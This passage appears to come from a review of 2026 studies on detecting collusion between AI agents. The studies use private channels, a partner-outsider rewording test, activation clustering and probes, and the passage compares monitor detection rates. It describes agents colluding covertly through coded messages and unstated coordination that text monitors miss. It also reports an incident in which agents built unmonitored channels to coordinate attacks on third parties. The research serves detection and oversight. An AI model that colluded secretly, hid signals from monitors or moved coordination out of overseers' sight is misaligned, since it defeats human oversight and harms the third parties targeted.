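If two partners each missed out on 1 point and their teammates each missed out on 4, the advantage is 3. A language model judge also rates the agents' messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

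In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a private channel but no instruction to collude. In a second version, they also told the pair to maximise its combined reward. They tested 19 models and compared both versions with teams that had only a public channel.

| Version | Models whose pair gained an advantage | Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 | 2 |
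| Private channel and instruction | 15 | 15 |

When agents had only a private channel, pairs from at least nine models gained at their teammates' expense while the judge's score barely changed. In a sample message from this version, which most managers would see nothing wrong with, one agent says which task it is taking and suggests that the two avoid duplicates.

The evidence for hidden collusion is weaker than these counts suggest. If the private channel had no effect, about half the models would show some gain by chance, and at least 11 of the 19 would do so about a third of the time. The two columns also have different thresholds, since any gain counts in the first but the second requires a full point. Nakamura and colleagues add that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of giving two agents more opportunity to communicate.

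Messages can also make agents look more collusive than they are. Some agents used their messages to plan collusion but then often made choices that weren't collusive. A judge that read only the messages would have accused them anyway.

The team's total score isn't a reliable sign of collusion either. In a hospital task, the researchers told some coalitions to put their own reward first. Coalitions that included the agent distributing supplies usually gained an advantage, yet the team's overall regret stayed at 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for honest teams. The advantage showed only in a comparison of members with non-members, which an observer can't make without already suspecting someone.

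### Replacing the listener

A message may also contain a code that only its intended recipient understands. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) looks for signs of such codes in the recipient's behaviour instead of trying to decode the message.

The experiment uses the simulated metal market in which GPT-4.1 sellers exchanged messages, this time with three sellers and three buyers run by a DeepSeek model. In some markets, the first letter of seller A's message is a code for whether seller B should keep or lower its price. The investigator takes a prompt that B received, rewords A's message without changing its meaning, and runs B's model again. If B was following the code, its price may change.

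The investigator then does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of B's model that has the public history but lacks B's private instructions and notes. For each listener, the effect of the rewording is

change = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of action a before and after. Suppose B lowers its price 80 percent of the time after the original message and 20 percent of the time after the reworded one, and otherwise keeps it. B's change is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the outsider lowers its price half the time in both cases, its change is zero, and the gap between partner and outsider is 0.6. Denamganaï also subtracts the variation that appears when the same prompt runs twice.

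Because the partner and the outsider run on the same model, ordinary similarity between copies shouldn't produce a gap.

Denamganaï ran ten markets of each kind. For comparison, another language model judged whether each market contained collusion, first from A's messages alone and then from every seller's messages.

| Market | Gap | Flagged from A's messages | Flagged from all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
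| No collusion | −0.02 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| A and B share a bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, A states its plan openly | −0.10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and code | 0.59 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, code and stated plan | 0.48 to 0.53 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The gap was large only in markets with a code. Neither method could detect sellers that colluded because of a shared bonus. The partner–outsider test had no code to find, and the monitor that read all the messages flagged these markets almost exactly as often as the honest ones.

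Whether the nine flags in the first row were mistakes depends on the definition of collusion. Denamganaï attributes them to sellers who talked openly about price floors. The market counts as honest because nobody told the sellers to collude or gave them a shared bonus, but human sellers who discussed price floors could well attract an antitrust investigation.

The positive results come from one model and a deliberately simple code. The researcher had told B how the code worked, and A's messages came from a script. The experiment shows that the test can detect a working code in a message's wording, but not that agents invent such codes themselves. Two agents with a harmless private shorthand might also show a gap, so a gap doesn't prove collusion.

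### Mapping connections between internal states

A language model or other neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it produces an answer. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, use these to look for groups of connected agents. They estimate the mutual information between each pair of agents' activations, treat these estimates as link strengths in a network, and split the network where the links are weakest.

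Simply cutting the fewest links would often separate one poorly connected agent from everyone else. The method therefore looks for a split with a low value of

(strength of links cut / total for group 1) + (strength of links cut / total for group 2)

where a group's total adds up the link strengths of each member. Suppose A and B have a link of 0.9, C and D have a link of 0.8, and every other pair has a link of 0.1. Separating A and B from C and D gives 0.4/2.2 + 0.4/2.0, or about 0.38. Separating A from the other three gives about 1.35. With many agents, checking every split would take too long, so the researchers use a standard approximation based on an eigenvector of the network (hence "spectral" split). It assigns each agent a positive or negative number, and agents with the same sign form a group.

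Berg and colleagues tested the method on 12 small networks trained to coordinate in three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. The first split kept every group intact in four of five runs, and further splits recovered all six pairs in every run. When two networks switched groups during training, the method found the new groups in all five runs, although the networks' rewards soon returned to their earlier level.

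In a control experiment, the researchers trained each agent separately to imitate one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule agreed on 98.4 percent of their choices, so methods that grouped agents by behaviour sorted them perfectly into three groups. The internal-state method found no meaningful groups, which was correct because the agents were not connected.

This control is only partly reassuring, because the false groups reappeared when Berg and colleagues measured the agents' internal states using the same inputs for all agents instead of different random inputs for each. In the main experiment, members of a group had received the same target as part of their input, and the networks had no other connection during the measurement. The method may therefore have detected shared information in both cases, and honest bidders can also have information in common.

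The researchers also applied the method to a single small language model, rather than to separate language-model agents. They gave the model texts about four people and treated its activations at the four names as if they were agents. In all five runs, the method split the names into the teams described in the text. When the team labels conflicted with who actually worked together, it grouped the names by label. Berg and colleagues suggest using the method to select cases for closer investigation, not as proof of collusion.

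### Training a probe to recognise colluders

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on NARCBench, a set of simulated committees in which two of the four agents may secretly agree to push for a particular decision. The probe learns a direction d that separates colluders from honest agents, and gives an agent with activations z the score

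s = z · d

The researchers then combine the agents' scores. One method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. For example, scores of 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and −0.2 give 2.0. The researchers prove that each method is a standard likelihood test under particular assumptions about how collusion affects the scores. No method was best in every task.

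The researchers report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. They trained the probes on committees, then tested them on a blackjack game in which one player secretly signalled the card count to another through ordinary table talk. The best method on each of four models scored 0.99 to 1.00. A Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts detected only 11 of the 20 collusive games, even when given examples from the probes' training data.

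These scores are high but come from only 20 collusive and 20 honest games, too few to measure a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Reporting the best method for each model also overstates performance, since an investigator wouldn't know in advance which method to use. The probes transferred only partly to settings where agents colluded without being told to. In one of those settings, agents mentioned their coordination in 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so transcripts would have revealed almost none of the collusion.

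Earlier work cited by Rose and colleagues found that monitoring a model's written reasoning becomes unreliable when training puts pressure on that reasoning.

### What happens when the votes are hidden

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) argue that high scores like these partly reflect how researchers design the tests. They reran the NARCBench committee scenarios with three to eight agents, who discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 committees, some agents had instructions to steer the group towards a chosen option, and they succeeded in 412 of them.

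Collusion counted as successful when every colluder voted for the chosen option, so the votes reveal most of what a monitor is trying to detect. Mohsin and Rahman call this outcome leakage. A rule that flagged any committee with a vote for that option had an AUROC of 0.990, but it detected nothing before the vote. Two language models that judged the discussions had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

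The researchers therefore scored all 1,000 attempts before the vote, with each monitor's threshold set to a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

| Monitor | Attempts detected |
|---|---|
| Rule based on votes | 0% |
| Probe trained on the original NARCBench committees | 7% |
| Two language-model judges | 10% and 25% |
| Two trained text classifiers | 18% and 20% |
| Probe trained on colluders and a wide range of honest agents | 86% |
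| Probe trained on agents' free choices | 45% |

After the vote, the strongest probe had detected 98 percent of successful attempts. Its rate fell to 86 percent mostly because that figure also includes failed attempts, of which it detected 81 percent. This implies that it detected about 93 percent of the successful ones, so it depended on the votes much less than the judges did.

The original probe still had an AUROC of 0.76, which shows that AUROC is a poor guide to performance at a strict threshold. If one committee in 100 colluded, only about 7 percent of the committees it flagged would be collusive. But Mohsin and Rahman had chosen honest committees that were hard to distinguish from collusive ones. Of the 1,900 they used, 600 contained agents that coordinated in private for a legitimate reason, and 300 contained agents that were told to collude and refused.

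Text monitors faced a different limit, because in 57 percent of collusion attempts no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. Even a monitor given every agent's public position in each round detected only 5 percent of attempts.

### Receiving an instruction and acting on it

When Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe with the original method, it could not tell colluders from agents who refused (AUROC 0.46). They also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88 percent of colluders, but also 85 percent of refusers and 76 percent of agents who coordinated honestly. Both methods mostly detected that an agent had received special instructions.

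The strongest probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but the refusers' prompts included an extra sentence saying that they had declined. When the researchers reran the model on the same public messages without the instructions and private messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61. Some of that fall may have come from giving the probe an unfamiliar kind of input.

To separate the agents' decisions from their instructions, Mohsin and Rahman gave a new set of agents identical prompts and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices could still partly distinguish colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.73. Internal states therefore seem to contain some information about an agent's decision, though this probe detected fewer than half of the attempts in the table.

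Probes worked much better when the researchers trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The probes distinguished these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, though they may have detected some other trace of the training. No prompt mentioned collusion, so an investigator of such a coalition would find no written instruction to collude.

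### Who could obtain this evidence

Most of these methods require access that a market operator lacks.

| Evidence | What the investigator needs | Who is most likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | A record of each channel the agents use | The operator for its own platform, and the agents' firms for other channels |
| Regret in a shared task | Every agent's choices and the best possible result | The employer that set the task |
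| Partner–outsider test | Full logs of prompts, and access to the same model | The firm that runs the agent |
| Internal states | The ability to record activations | The model's developer, or a firm that runs an open model |

An operator may not know that a communication channel exists. Rose and colleagues describe the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents created channels that nobody was monitoring and used them to coordinate attacks on third parties.

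A competition authority or a court might obtain messages and logs from the firms involved. Investigators could then run the partner–outsider test without the model's weights, if the same version of the model was still available. Mapping connections between internal states would be harder, because investigators would need matching recordings from competing firms, which might use models from different developers.

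An investigator who can record a model's activations can usually read its prompts too, so a probe for instructions to collude adds little. Probes would be more useful where privacy rules keep the prompts hidden, or where the goal of colluding is in the model's weights.
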